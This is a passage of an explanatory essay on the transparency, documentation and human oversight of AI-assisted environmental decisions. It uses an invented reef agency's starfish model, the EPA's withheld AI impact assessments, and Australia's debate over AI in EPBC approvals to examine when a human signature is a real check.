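Disclosure means telling people that AI played a part in a decision, and what that part was. Everyone affected needs this, because people can't ask about the AI if they don't know it was used. Disclosure takes little effort, but a bare label is nearly useless. "AI-assisted" could mean that software corrected the spelling in a report, or that it wrote the population model behind a fishery closure. The advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility makes a similar complaint about the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *EPA Embrace of AI Yields More Questions Than Answers* (2026). It says the agency's draft plan for using evidence includes AI in water-pollution permitting but has no detailed information on how staff will use it.

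Documentation is a written account of how people and software made the model, including the data, assumptions and tests. A scientific panel needs it to review the model, and a modeller who inherits the model needs it to make changes safely. Auditors and judges may need it years later, after the people involved have left.

A model is interpretable if a person can follow how it gets from its inputs to its forecast. The reef agency's modeller should be able to explain what every term does. The signing officer needs to know why the model makes this forecast and what would change it. For example, the forecast may be high because currents carry larvae from two infested reefs nearby, and it would drop if a survey found few young starfish.

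A model is contestable if outsiders can test it, challenge its results and get an answer. The people who bear the consequences of a decision need this most. Newfoundland's inshore fishers could publish a critique of the northern cod estimates, but they could not make the government respond to it properly. Few dive operators could test a starfish model themselves, but their association could hire someone to do it if the agency shares the model and data and allows enough time.

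Ecologists who complain about "black boxes" often have several of these failures in mind. According to ThePrint's *AI is helping biodiversity research. Scientists can't see behind the algorithms* (2026), Jarić and colleagues use the term for a system that the people relying on it cannot independently inspect, evaluate, reproduce or even understand. Publishing a secret formula with three variables would solve this problem, but a neural network with a million parameters could still fit the description after publication.

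### What existing standards record

Ecologists already have good standards for documenting models. Volker Grimm and colleagues published the ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details) format in 2006 for models that simulate individual animals or people, and modellers now use it for other simulations. It has seven headings in a fixed order: the model's purpose and the patterns it should reproduce, its entities and scales, the order in which processes run, design concepts such as the role of chance, starting conditions, input data, and the details of each submodel. Another scientist should be able to rebuild the model from the description.

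The order in which a model applies events such as spawning and culling can change its forecast. Suppose a reef has 100 starfish, each starfish adds an average of 0.9 surviving young a year, and a vessel can remove 50 starfish. If the model applies the cull before spawning, the remaining 50 starfish produce 45 young, for a total of 95. If it applies the cull after spawning, the population grows to 190 and then falls to 140.

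ODD describes a finished model, and its companion standard, TRACE, covers how modellers built and tested it. Under the 2014 version of TRACE, modellers explain the problem the model is meant to solve, describe the model, assess the data and justify the main simplifications. They then show that the code matches the description, report how well the output fits known data and how much tuning that took, analyse which parameters matter most, and compare the output with data they did not use to develop the model. TRACE thus separates fitting known data from validation. Its developers also recommend that modellers keep a notebook as they work, since few people can reconstruct their reasons a year later.

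In 2020, Damaris Zurell and colleagues introduced ODMAP (Overview, Data, Model, Assessment and Prediction), a protocol for reporting species distribution models. Modellers who use it report where the species records came from, how they handled uneven surveys, which settings they chose, how they tested the map and where it extrapolates beyond the data.

Machine-learning developers use model cards, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2019. A card is a short summary for people who will use a model rather than rebuild it. It covers intended and unsuitable uses, training and test data, ethical concerns, and performance for each relevant group. Mitchell and colleagues were thinking mainly of groups of people, but for a reef model the groups could be regions. A card for Stewart and colleagues' starfish forecast should show how much worse it performs in the far north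 and far south. The reef agency would probably want a TRACE document for its panel and a card for its signing officer.

Documents alone often leave gaps. *Effective Conservation Decisions Require Models Designed for Purpose* reproduced existing models of boreal caribou in Ontario, but only because the developers shared their data and code and were willing to discuss how they had made the models. Someone trying to reproduce an AI-built model might have nobody to ask about some of its terms, so the written record has to include the explanations a developer would otherwise give.

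### What an AI-built model needs in addition

All four standards were designed for models whose design choices people could explain. For an AI-built model, the agency should also record the AI system used, the prompts, the rejected candidate models, the variation between runs, and who accepted each assumption.

Officials, the public and affected communities need to be told more than the name of the AI system, because a provider can change the system without changing its name. Riera and Rodríguez de la Vega (2026), in *Ecology at a Crossroads*, argue that generative AI models have become fluid services, which makes replication impossible in principle. Their argument is strongest where the AI produces the result directly. Alvarado and Hufton (2026), in *Don't black box your research*, cite a distinction from a tutorial by Dunn and colleagues. A language model is "on the data path" if data pass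 through it every time someone runs the analysis, and "off" the path if it only produced something the analysis uses, such as code. If the model is off the path, careful validation and an archived copy of the code may be enough to reproduce the results.

Once the agency has finalized the equations AIME wrote, it no longer needs AIME to make forecasts. Anyone with the archived equations and data can reproduce the starfish forecast, even if the language model no longer exists, but they can't reproduce the search that led to the equations, so the agency has to save what the search produced. A language model that drafts the officer's summaries is used every time, so the agency should keep every input and output, along with the model version that produced it.

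Prompts matter because they can contain the modeller's own ideas. If a modeller suggested that water temperature might cause outbreaks, a temperature term in the final equations is weaker evidence for that idea than if the system had included the term without the suggestion.

The number of rejected candidates shows how much room there was for luck. Suppose a worthless model has a 1% chance of passing a test. If the system tries 400 worthless models and their results are independent, about four will pass, and the chance that at least one passes is

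1 − 0.99^400 ≈ 0.98

A panel that sees only the winning model would think that model had passed a demanding test. This problem remains in a real search, even though each candidate descends from earlier ones and the results are therefore not independent. Another reason to keep rejected models that scored almost as well as the winner is that the agency can check whether they would have led it to send the vessel to the same reef. Repeat runs serve a similar purpose, as SPELL's unstable feeding links showed.

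The software can log almost all of this automatically, but only a person can accept an assumption. Recording who accepted it means a later inquiry will have someone to question. The modeller should write down why each doubtful term seemed good enough to keep.

A short record for the invented reef agency might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to send the control vessel to Reef 14 in November |
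| Part played by AI | A language model wrote the equations. An agency modeller ran them and wrote this record. |
| AI system | Name, exact version, dates of use and search settings |
| Prompts | Three, all in the archive. The second suggested water temperature as a cause of outbreaks. |
| Candidates | 400 scored. Six came within 2% of the best score, and four of those six forecast an outbreak on Reef 14. |
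| Repeat runs | Ten. Eight of the final models forecast an outbreak, and seven contain a temperature term. |
| Main assumption in doubt | More larvae survive in warm water. The modeller (named) accepted this on 12 September because it improved the forecast for two of three earlier warm summers. |
| Known weakness | No test on summers warmer than 2024 |
| Withheld | Survey data from one culturally restricted site. An independent auditor may see them. |
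| Challenges | A named officer replies in writing within ten working days. |

An officer could read this in a few minutes and see that the temperature term came from a prompt and had failed in one of three warm summers. The obvious next question would be how warm the coming summer is likely to be.

Keeping good records takes time, and few employers reward that work. In *Human-centric skills are essential for the responsible and rigorous application of AI*, Kendall-Bar, Payne and colleagues call preparing clean code, data descriptions and model cards "invisible labor". An agency that wants full records will have to budget for them, but it could reasonably ask for less when a model is used only to help plan next year's surveys.

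### The case for interpretable models

A complete record can still describe a model that nobody understands. In a 2019 paper, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that agencies and companies should avoid such models for high-stakes decisions where they can (*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*).

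Rudin criticises the common practice of keeping a black-box model and adding a second, simpler model to explain it. If the simpler model always agreed with the black box, nobody would need the black box. A simpler model that agreed 90% of the time would give wrong explanations for the other 10% of cases. In a starfish programme that visits 200 reefs a year, the agency could give a false account of why it chose 20 of them, and nobody could tell from the explanations which ones were false.

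Rudin argues that the greater accuracy often claimed for black boxes is a myth, at least for data that come as meaningful variables such as age or temperature. For example, on data from Florida, three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to assess whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Rudin expects such results because, when many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

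Rudin suggests that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. A milder rule would require anyone offering a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Stewart and colleagues did something close to this when they compared their starfish forecast with a ranking by recent starfish density, which anyone can understand. The ranking did at least as well, so an agency that took Rudin's advice might use it on surveyed reefs and the forecast elsewhere.

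Interpretable models are harder to build for images and sound. A single pixel means nothing by itself, and neural networks usually identify animals in photographs much better than short lists of rules do. Rudin accepts this difficulty and has worked on networks that explain a classification by showing similar parts of known images.

The philosopher Alex John London objected in 2019 that medicine often does without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and London argues that careful testing of accuracy matters more than an explanation. His argument is good where testing is thorough. But a drug trial can involve thousands of patients much like those who will later take the drug, whereas a reef forecaster has few outbreaks to learn from, and the warming sea may make future outbreaks unlike past ones. The weaker the tests, the more an agency gains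 from being able to read the model to spot a relationship that will not hold next summer.

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that "interpretability" has no single meaning. A simple type of equation with hundreds of variables can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Conventional whole-ecosystem models can also have thousands of parameters, too many for any signing officer to follow. A rule requiring interpretable models would have to specify who must understand them and how long they would have to do so.

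### Why a readable equation is not enough

AIME's equations are readable, but reading an equation reveals what it does and not why it is there. Suppose the starfish equation comes back with an extra term at the end:

S(t+1) = S(t) + e·a·C(t)·S(t) − m·S(t) − q·S(t)²

The new term, with parameter q, makes each starfish more likely to die when starfish are crowded. An ecologist would find that plausible, because disease spreads faster in a crowd. But the term would also improve the fit if divers undercounted crowded starfish, which hide under coral and one another. The counts would then level off at high densities even if the population kept growing. The language model may have added the term simply because textbook equations often include one.

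The explanation matters to the agency because it affects where the vessel should go. If crowding kills starfish, a dense outbreak may thin out by itself and the vessel could go elsewhere. If the term only makes up for poor counts, the outbreak will continue and the starfish will eat the coral. Divers could check which explanation is right by comparing the number of starfish they count on a crowded reef with the number they find and inject over repeated visits.

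Several simple models that assume different biology may fit equally well, so the abundance of well-fitting models that makes Rudin hopeful is a difficulty here. If a court asked why staff chose one model over the others, the divers' comparison would be a much better answer than the equation.

### Who should provide what

So far the work has fallen mostly on the agency and its modeller. Ammar, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology*, spread it more widely. Their roadmap has six principles:

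- test models on varied data and again before each new use
- keep them transparent, lawful and open to audit
- control the quality of evidence taken from the internet
- deal with gaps in capacity and uneven effects
- respect communities' authority over data
- use no more data and computing power than the question needs.

Ammar and colleagues divide the duties among six groups. Researchers validate and document models. Conservation organisations monitor how the tools work in the field and involve the people affected. Government agencies handle legal compliance and make audits possible, funders attach conditions to funding, journals enforce reporting standards, and policymakers set thresholds and rules. This division is sensible, but it does not settle who is accountable when two groups each assume the other has done a task. If a funder pays for no validation and the researchers do none, the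 agency still has to decide whether to accept the model.

Two of their recommendations would help the reef agency immediately. One is to set performance thresholds before using a model, ideally with the people who will rely on it, so that nobody can lower the standard after seeing the results. The other is to give an independent reviewer audit access to a model's code, data and records, even if these are not public.

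Ammar and colleagues illustrate the roadmap with the British Bat Survey, which estimates population trends for bats in the United Kingdom. Volunteers put out sound recorders, and an AI program called BatDetect2 identifies species from pictures of the calls. It is set to catch as many real calls as possible, so it also raises false alarms, and experts check uncertain identifications and those of rare species. The corrected identifications help train later versions. The Bat Conservation Trust publishes annual reports on its methods, shares the species records and filters out frequencies that could contain human speech. The results are used in national biodiversity indicators but not in enforcement.

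The survey is a good example of documentation and expert checking, although one of the paper's authors works for the Trust and the case study gives no error rates. It is a less useful guide to AI-built models, because nobody can check an equation for next year's starfish by looking at it, whereas an expert can often identify a species by looking at a recorded call. The survey also keeps only selected audio to save storage, so if someone later doubts a population trend, an auditor cannot recheck recordings that the Trust has deleted. Ammar and colleagues recognise this kind of problem elsewhere in the paper and call for AI systems that process data in the field to document what they discard.

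### When not to publish

Publishing some information can do harm. Kendall-Bar and colleagues mention the precise locations of endangered species, which poachers and collectors could use. Agencies can blur coordinates, for example by giving only the 10-kilometre square in which a rare orchid grows, but outsiders who rerun the model on blurred data will get different results. A detailed map of predicted habitat can also reveal the locations that were blurred. Audit access works better, because a botanist with no stake in the decision can check the exact data without releasing them.

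Indigenous communities may have their own reasons to restrict data, and deciding for them would repeat an old wrong. Scientists often follow the FAIR principles, which make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. These principles help people use data but don't address whether the people it came from consent to that use. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance therefore published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019. Ammar and colleagues recommend applying both sets, with community consent at every stage and labels that show later users what the community permits. The bat survey illustrates only the FAIR principles.

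Suppose Traditional Owners, the Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander people with customary rights over a reef, tell the agency where starfish first appeared at a culturally restricted site. Under CARE, they could let the agency use the observation for this year's forecast but not publish it or give it to the AI developer for training. The agency should note in the public record that restricted data exist, as in the sample record, so outsiders know why their own results may differ.

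*A reflexive artificial intelligence governance for transformative change in sustainability* (Hausmann, Toivonen and Cortés-Capano, 2026) argues that this kind of consultation can still be too narrow. Transparency and ethics rules often aim to improve an AI system without addressing how it shifts authority from one group to another. The paper calls for communities to help decide whether to use AI at all, and for refusal to count as a legitimate outcome. A US fisheries agency could not promise a community a veto over its whole assessment, because the law requires the best available science. Agencies have more freedom over decisions such as which reefs to visit first, and could agree with a community on what role, if any, an AI ranking should have in them.

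Commercial secrecy deserves less weight because it mostly protects the seller. Ivan Jarić, quoted in the University of Exeter's *Scientists increasingly depend on 'black-box' tools they cannot control or fully understand*, said that private companies often own these tools and deliberately limit information about how they work. A company may have a fair claim to keep its general search software private, but it has a much weaker claim to withhold the starfish equations that the software produced for a public agency.

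*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, requires US federal agencies to release AI code as open-source software where practicable. One exception applies when a contract prevents release, so an agency can lose the power to publish by signing a bad contract. Under the memorandum, an agency that cannot see the code should test the system by querying it, or by giving the seller test data and getting the results back. These tests can show how often a model is wrong but are less likely to show why.

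### The EPA's withheld assessments

Agencies may also want to keep their deliberations private, and in 2026 this led to a dispute over the EPA's AI tools. The same White House memorandum requires federal agencies to complete an impact assessment before they deploy "high-impact" AI. The assessment must cover the tool's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, its possible effects on the public, its costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment. The person who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's comments and sign.

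PEER (2026) announced on March 5, 2026 that it had requested records from the EPA under the Freedom of Information Act, including records on how the agency used AI to assess chemicals. "These tools are agency policy written in code," said Kevin Bell of the Free Information Group, which filed the requests for PEER. According to PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA's Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026), the agency replied that it had found only two types of relevant record: its 2025 list of AI uses and its "Final Impact assessments for high-impact EPA AI tools". It withheld the assessments. The two groups announced an appeal on September 15.

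The EPA cited the deliberative process privilege, which lets agencies withhold records of internal discussions before a decision. The rationale is that officials will give franker advice if they don't expect it to become public. In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court applied the privilege to draft opinions on whether a proposed EPA rule would endanger protected species. It held that a document is final only if the agency treats it as its settled position.

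PEER seems to have the better argument for any tool already in use, because the EPA called the assessments final and signing to accept the risk looks like a decision. The EPA could answer that an assessment only informs the choice to deploy a tool, but this would be more convincing for a tool still awaiting approval. Even where the privilege applies, an agency must normally release factual material that it can separate from the advice. This would probably include a summary of training data or a table of test results, which an outside scientist would most want.

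The memorandum's table of required agency actions includes publishing AI strategies, lists of AI uses and summaries of any waivers, but not impact assessments. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so outsiders have to rely on freedom-of-information law.

How an agency classifies a tool matters even more, because a tool that is not high-impact needs no assessment. AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on matters such as rights, health or safety. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026), by lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, counted 82 items in the 2025 edition of EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, the agency's public list of its AI projects. The EPA classified only one tool in use as high-impact, and it helps choose which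 hazardous-waste sites to inspect. A second high-impact tool, for enforcing rules on lead paint, was not yet in use. One pilot summarises public comments and drafts replies, but the agency did not classify it as high-impact, on the ground that the output is not the principal basis for a decision. The high-impact label also does not cover a tool that ranks scientific studies for a review of air-quality standards, although staff may never read a study ranked near the bottom.

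The definition of high-impact AI does not mention wildlife, fisheries or ecosystems. It does include "strategic assets or resources", which could arguably cover a valuable fish stock. A model for culling starfish would be much harder to fit under that definition. If the reef agency were American, it could probably use its outbreak model without an impact assessment, and a dive operator who asked for one might receive only a line from the agency's list of AI projects.

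## When a human signature is a real check

Agencies that use AI in environmental decisions often reassure the public that a person will have the final say. Australia's environment department (DCCEEW) promises in its *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* that it always uses AI with human oversight or intervention and that humans always make the final decisions. How much this protects anyone depends on what the person approves and whether they could find a mistake before signing.

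### What the person approves

Human sign-off means that a machine's output has no effect until a named person formally approves it. Usually someone approves every output, which policymakers often call having a "human in the loop". At the invented reef agency, software would draft each dispatch order, and the vessel would stay in port until the signing officer approved the order.

Under supervision, the software's choice takes effect unless somebody stops it. The software would send the vessel, and a duty officer could call it back. This is not sign-off in the strict sense, because the vessel would sail even if the duty officer never reviewed the decision. Supervision makes sense when waiting for approval would cause harm, as with floodgates that must open within minutes. A starfish outbreak develops over months, so the reef agency has time to get a person's approval first.

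An agency can also approve a system once, in advance. The head of the reef agency might accept the starfish model in April, after the scientific panel's review, and use its ranking to decide every visit for a year. Nobody would then check whether a particular visit made sense, but one careful approval could be a better check than 200 hurried ones. The approval should lapse if the developer changes the model, or if the sea becomes warmer than in any year the agency used for testing.

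Checking each output can turn into relying on the system's approval without anyone deciding that it should. An officer who receives 40 dispatch orders on a Friday afternoon and signs them all in ten minutes has formally approved each one, but is really trusting whoever approved the system. If the agency never tested the system because it expected the officer to check each order, nobody has checked either the orders or the system.

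### What it takes to catch an error

To catch an error, an officer has to be able to recognise it, and for a starfish forecast that takes some knowledge of both reefs and AI. The officer also needs enough time, because a five-minute reading can easily miss a fault that an expert would find in an hour.

The officer also needs information that did not come from the AI. Someone who has only an AI-written summary can notice that it contradicts itself, but not that it leaves out last month's survey. A recent manta tow or a call to a dive operator could reveal the omission. Ehsan Nabavi of the Australian National University has warned that AI "shapes what gets seen and what gets ignored" during an assessment (Wilson, 2026, *AI to Power Medicines Approvals but Humans Will Still Call the Shots*). DCCEEW gives the example of using AI to check that submitted documents include all the relevant information.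 If the software wrongly passes documents that lack a survey of a rare frog, the officer may never notice that the survey is missing.

Finally, the officer needs the authority to refuse without penalty, and even extra paperwork can be a penalty. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, proposed in 2025 that if AI has found an application's information sufficient, an official who later wants more should have to give a robust justification. The firm reasonably wanted to spare applicants late demands for documents, but such a rule would make officials justify disagreeing with the AI while letting them agree without explanation. A fairer rule would require a short written reason either way.

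These conditions depend on each other. An expert who has a week for the review but no outside data will miss whatever the AI left out, and a well-informed officer whose director reverses every refusal will eventually stop refusing. The EU's rules for high-risk AI cover competence, training and authority but set no minimum time for a review. A decision made after a few minutes' thought might satisfy the *Pintarich* test and be legally valid, but it could still be careless.

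Most of these conditions concern how an organisation works, which researchers have studied less than they have studied models. In *Diving into AI*, Borgomeo, Holmes and colleagues (2026) reviewed AI for managing water quality, drawing partly on a workshop with regulators, companies and others in England. They found mature work on prediction and efficiency but far less attention to users' needs and organisational constraints. They also found few examples of regulators and other decision-makers adopting these tools.

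### Green's objection to oversight policies

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that staff be free to overrule the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

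Green argues first that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them. Experiments on automation bias suggest that they often follow bad advice and also override good advice. The policies therefore don't provide the protection they are supposed to provide.

Green also argues that promising human review does harm, because it legitimises flawed tools. Suppose the reef agency's panel finds that a model is wrong about most of the outbreaks it predicts. That finding might end the project. But if the agency adds that an officer will review every forecast, the project can go ahead, even though nobody has shown that the officer can tell good forecasts from bad ones. When a forecast fails, the officer becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame instead of the people who chose the model.

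Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

One reply is that a signature gives the decision a named person who must answer for it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's lawyers, who support some uses of AI in planning, insist that a human must be responsible and accountable for the final approval. Otherwise, a parliamentary committee or a court might have nobody to question. Expecting to be questioned can also make the officer more careful.

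This is a good reason to keep the signature, but it does not answer Green's complaint that agencies treat the signature as evidence of safety. An officer can be fully answerable for a decision without having had any chance to spot the error in it. Two signatures could address both concerns. The officer would sign for the individual decision, and a senior manager would sign for the choice of system and for the time and information the officer receives. If the manager allowed 15 minutes for each review, an inquiry could ask the manager to explain that limit.

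### The Australian dispute

Australians debated this publicly in 2026. Under the Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act 1999 (EPBC Act), a project needs federal approval if it is likely to have a significant impact on threatened species, World Heritage sites or certain other protected matters. Mining companies complain that approval takes too long. In March, Business News' *Minerals Council of Australia, Amazon in push for AI-powered environmental approvals* (2026) reported that the industry and Amazon wanted government agencies to use AI to speed it up.

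The Minerals Council of Australia, which represents mining companies, describes the plan in *Minerals Week 2026* (2026). It asked the federal government for A$13 million for a three-year pilot, with Amazon Web Services as a partner. It said the average decision on a resources project took 3.8 years in 2025, up from 2.3 years in 2019, and estimated that the pilot could bring long-term benefits of up to A$1 billion.

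The pilot would produce four tools. An interactive coach would help companies prepare their submissions, and a quality check would look for mistakes before the companies submitted them. Another tool would combine and track map data. The last would compare risks, although the council did not explain in its announcement what it would compare them with. The council expected the first tool to take 12–20 weeks and all four to take 6–12 months. It described the pilot as a trial of "AI support for human decision-making" that would free regulators to concentrate on the most complex and risky projects.

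The description fits some of the tools better than others. If the coach gives a company bad advice, an assessor still has to read the resulting application. But a risk comparison could influence how closely the assessor reads it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer had already warned that using AI to analyse risks or predict impacts for a particular EPBC decision might be problematic, and that using it to generate a likely outcome from past decisions would be highly problematic.

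The Biodiversity Council, an expert group founded by 11 Australian universities, replied on April 7 with *Robodebt for the environment* (2026). The council accepted that AI could help with simple tasks but objected to automating assessment decisions. Lis Ashby, who leads its policy work, said the EPBC Act is full of vague language and ministerial discretion. Ashby argued that vague rules already slow down human assessors and would be an even bigger problem for an AI tool.

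That is clearly true of software that applies fixed rules, such as a maximum building height. But a language model will readily apply a vague standard and produce a confidently worded paragraph about whether an impact is "unacceptable", and a reviewer then has no firm standard for showing that the paragraph is wrong. Clearer rules would therefore help the person checking the draft at least as much as the software that wrote it. Australia has been writing new national environmental standards, but in August 2026 The Point's *‘Historic’ environmental standards slammed as ‘vague’ and ‘toothless’* reported that critics found them vague too.

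The ecologist David Lindenmayer raised concerns about the lack of data. He and his colleagues found that a third of Australia's threatened species had never been monitored, and that the data on most of the others were poor or patchy. Human assessors fill the gaps by asking experts about unpublished records, and they know to distrust an old survey if a fire has since burned the site. Lindenmayer also asked how AI would consult Elders about important cultural sites. An AI tool might at least flag species with no recent records, so that the assessor would know whom to call. The danger is that a tool will report that a site has no cockatoos because it found no records of them.

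The council also feared that officials would rubber-stamp flawed outputs. Hugh Possingham, a conservation scientist at the University of Queensland, would let AI speed up first drafts based on standard material. To prevent rubber-stamping, he would have a trained officer who knows the Act review every draft thoroughly and make the scientific assessment. He argued that only people with the knowledge and experience to complete an assessment themselves can review one critically and recognise when to challenge it.

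Possingham's rule seems right about the errors that matter most. Any careful reader can find a wrong date or a broken reference, but only someone who knows when the birds breed will notice that a draft relies on a bird survey done in the wrong season. The rule is too strict for a few specialised checks, since a statistician who has never assessed a mine can still find an arithmetical mistake, but it is a sensible requirement for the person who signs.

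Possingham also doubted that an AI tool could learn to do the job from past approvals, because 20 years of decisions under the Act had failed to protect the environment. A tool trained on those decisions could match them perfectly and still be bad at protecting species.

The two councils were partly arguing about different proposals. The Biodiversity Council attacked automated decisions, while the Minerals Council said that people would keep making the decisions. But they did disagree about what to do first with A$13 million. Possingham would have spent it on assessors, after the government had written more explicit rules.

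### Is it another Robodebt?

The Biodiversity Council's title refers to a welfare scandal. From 2015 to 2019 an Australian government scheme, later known as Robodebt, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. For example, someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, had a yearly income of A$26,000. Averaging gave A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those with no work, so the person appeared to have hidden earnings and received a demand for repayment.

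Before the scheme, staff had examined such mismatches individually. Robodebt removed most of that work and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it kept using the method. In 2019 it conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. In 2021 a federal judge said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In 2023 a Royal Commission condemned the scheme as "neither fair nor legal".

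Lindenmayer argues in *Robodebt for the environment* that AI-drafted environmental assessments would resemble Robodebt, with flawed data and automation replacing expert judgement and the system repeating its errors at scale. The point about scale is strong because human assessors will vary in their mistakes, whereas an AI tool that overlooks a species may overlook it in every assessment it drafts.

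The comparison is weak in other ways. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI, and its central rule was clear but wrong, whereas the Biodiversity Council complains that the EPBC Act's rules are unclear. Robodebt also removed the official from many of the debt decisions, while the Minerals Council proposed to keep one involved. Robodebt therefore shows what can happen when an agency abolishes a human check, which is not quite the same as having a poor one.

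Robodebt saved work largely because staff no longer checked each case, and this financial incentive is the most useful parallel for environmental assessments. If a government expects AI to save money on them, and most of the remaining cost is the time officers spend reviewing drafts, it will be tempted to cut that time, which it could do without removing the signature requirement.

The environmental case is also more worrying because mistakes are easier to miss. People who received false debts knew that something was wrong, and some complained, appealed and sued. A mining company will not complain about an approval it should not have received, and if nobody was monitoring the frogs on the site, nobody may ever learn that they are gone.

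### What the government decided

The government was already planning to use AI when the Minerals Council made its proposal. In 2025 Murray Watt, the environment minister, said the government would pilot AI for "more streamlined decision making" (DCCEEW transcript, *Press conference, Canberra*). That same year, ANU Policy Brief's *Those pushing AI as a quick fix to Australia’s housing crisis* compared the idea with Robodebt.

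The federal budget of May 12, 2026 provided much more than A$13 million, but for a broader purpose. The Australian Government's *Budget Paper No. 2* (2026) gives DCCEEW and the new National Environmental Protection Agency A$105.9 million over four years to modernise environmental information, data and digital systems, "including through the use of artificial intelligence". It does not mention the Minerals Council's pilot or specify how much of the money is for AI.

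Evans (2026), in *$100m Plan to Use AI to Speed up Housing*, reported that the money would pay for a tool to guide applicants and share environmental data. DCCEEW told Wilson that it was already testing an early version and that decisions would "always be made by assessment officers, not by AI". As the government has described it so far, the tool resembles the Minerals Council's coach more than the council's risk comparison. Nic Suzor, a law professor at Queensland University of Technology, told Wilson that AI offers the greatest benefit and the least risk when governments use it to open up and index data scattered across departments.

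By itself, the promise about assessment officers meets none of the conditions for a real check. DCCEEW's transparency statement adds that each use of AI has an executive sponsor and a business owner, who must assess and monitor its risks, which is close to having a second signature. The best evidence that the oversight works would be how long officers spend on AI-assisted work and how often they reject the results, but the statement gives neither figure.

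Possingham's preference for hiring people received some indirect support two weeks after the budget. Watt told a parliamentary committee that a "strike team" of departmental staff had approved 35,675 homes since August 2025, against a target of 26,000 (Australian Senate, *Proof Committee Hansard*, 2026). He credited the officers and did not mention AI. But the homes were in only 34 developments, and the total doesn't measure the quality of the assessments.

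### The US Interior Department and PermitAI

The US Department of the Interior, which manages about a fifth of the country's land, has made a similar promise. In 2025 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum issued an order on AI that covers subjects including energy development and permitting. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, the order directs staff to ensure the department keeps "oversight and accountability" and requires a "human-in-the-loop". The order also asserts that AI has already streamlined environmental reviews.

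An agency can call a review "human-in-the-loop" without specifying who the human is, what that person reads or how long they spend reading it. Beveridge & Diamond, a law firm that advises businesses, points out that agencies are being pushed to complete reviews faster while they are cutting staff. With fewer staff, agencies have less time for each review and perhaps fewer people who could have written one. The firm advises companies to make sure agencies supervise their AI properly and document how people reached the decision, because opponents may raise the use of AI in court.

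Federal staff could use tools such as PermitAI. The US Department of Energy's *Faster, Better Permitting with PermitAI* (2025) describes how the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a government research centre, is drawing on decades of environmental documents to make permitting faster and better. By August 2025 the project's collection included past reviews from the Interior and Agriculture departments and the Army Corps of Engineers, according to Route Fifty's *How a national lab is using data and AI* (2025). The developers had built a tool for handling public comments and planned another to help draft environmental impact statements. In 2026 the Minerals Council cited PermitAI as a success but said it was still in testing.

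PermitAI's comment tool lets users see which comments it is drawing on and make changes. An official can therefore check a sentence against its source in seconds instead of searching through thousands of pages. But checking sentences this way wouldn't reveal a biologist's objection that the tool had left out, so someone would also have to read a sample of the original comments.

Other accounts of US practice describe a modest role for AI. A piece published by Saul Ewing (2025), another law firm, describes AI output in environmental reviews as "first-level work before a human reviews it", used to summarise and not to decide. In June 2026, Bloomberg Government's *White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting* (2026) reported that the administration was spending $14 million on permitting tools at three agencies. The tools are designed not to use AI's full reasoning abilities, which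 may make their mistakes easier to spot. None of these accounts reports how often human reviewers found an error, so it is hard to know whether the reviews are working.

### What a real review costs

How many errors a reviewer catches can depend heavily on how long the review takes. In a hypothetical example, AI drafts 200 environmental assessments in a year, and 10 of them contain a serious error, such as a missed population of a threatened species. A full review takes 8 hours and catches 90% of the errors, while a 15-minute skim catches 20%.

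| | Full review | 15-minute skim |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 1,600 hours | 50 hours |
| Serious errors caught | 9 | 2 |
| Serious errors missed | 1 | 8 |

Either way, an officer signs all 200 assessments, and the signatures look the same. A member of the public who asked whether a human had approved each one would get a truthful yes in both cases.

The full review takes an extra 1,550 hours and catches seven more errors, or about 221 hours per error. That is more than five weeks of one officer's work for each, which seems worthwhile if the error would let a mine destroy a species' last known breeding site.

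The time looks more reasonable when compared with the time the AI saves. If an officer needs 40 hours to write an assessment from scratch, 200 assessments take 8,000 hours. AI drafting saves 6,400 of those hours with a full review and 7,950 with a skim, so an agency that reviews every draft properly still gets about 80% of the largest possible saving. The agency should also measure how many errors remain in assessments that people write, because one missed error in 200 might be an improvement.

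A skim is more useful if the errors have a common cause. If the officer has a separate 20% chance of noticing each of the ten errors, the chance of noticing at least one is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

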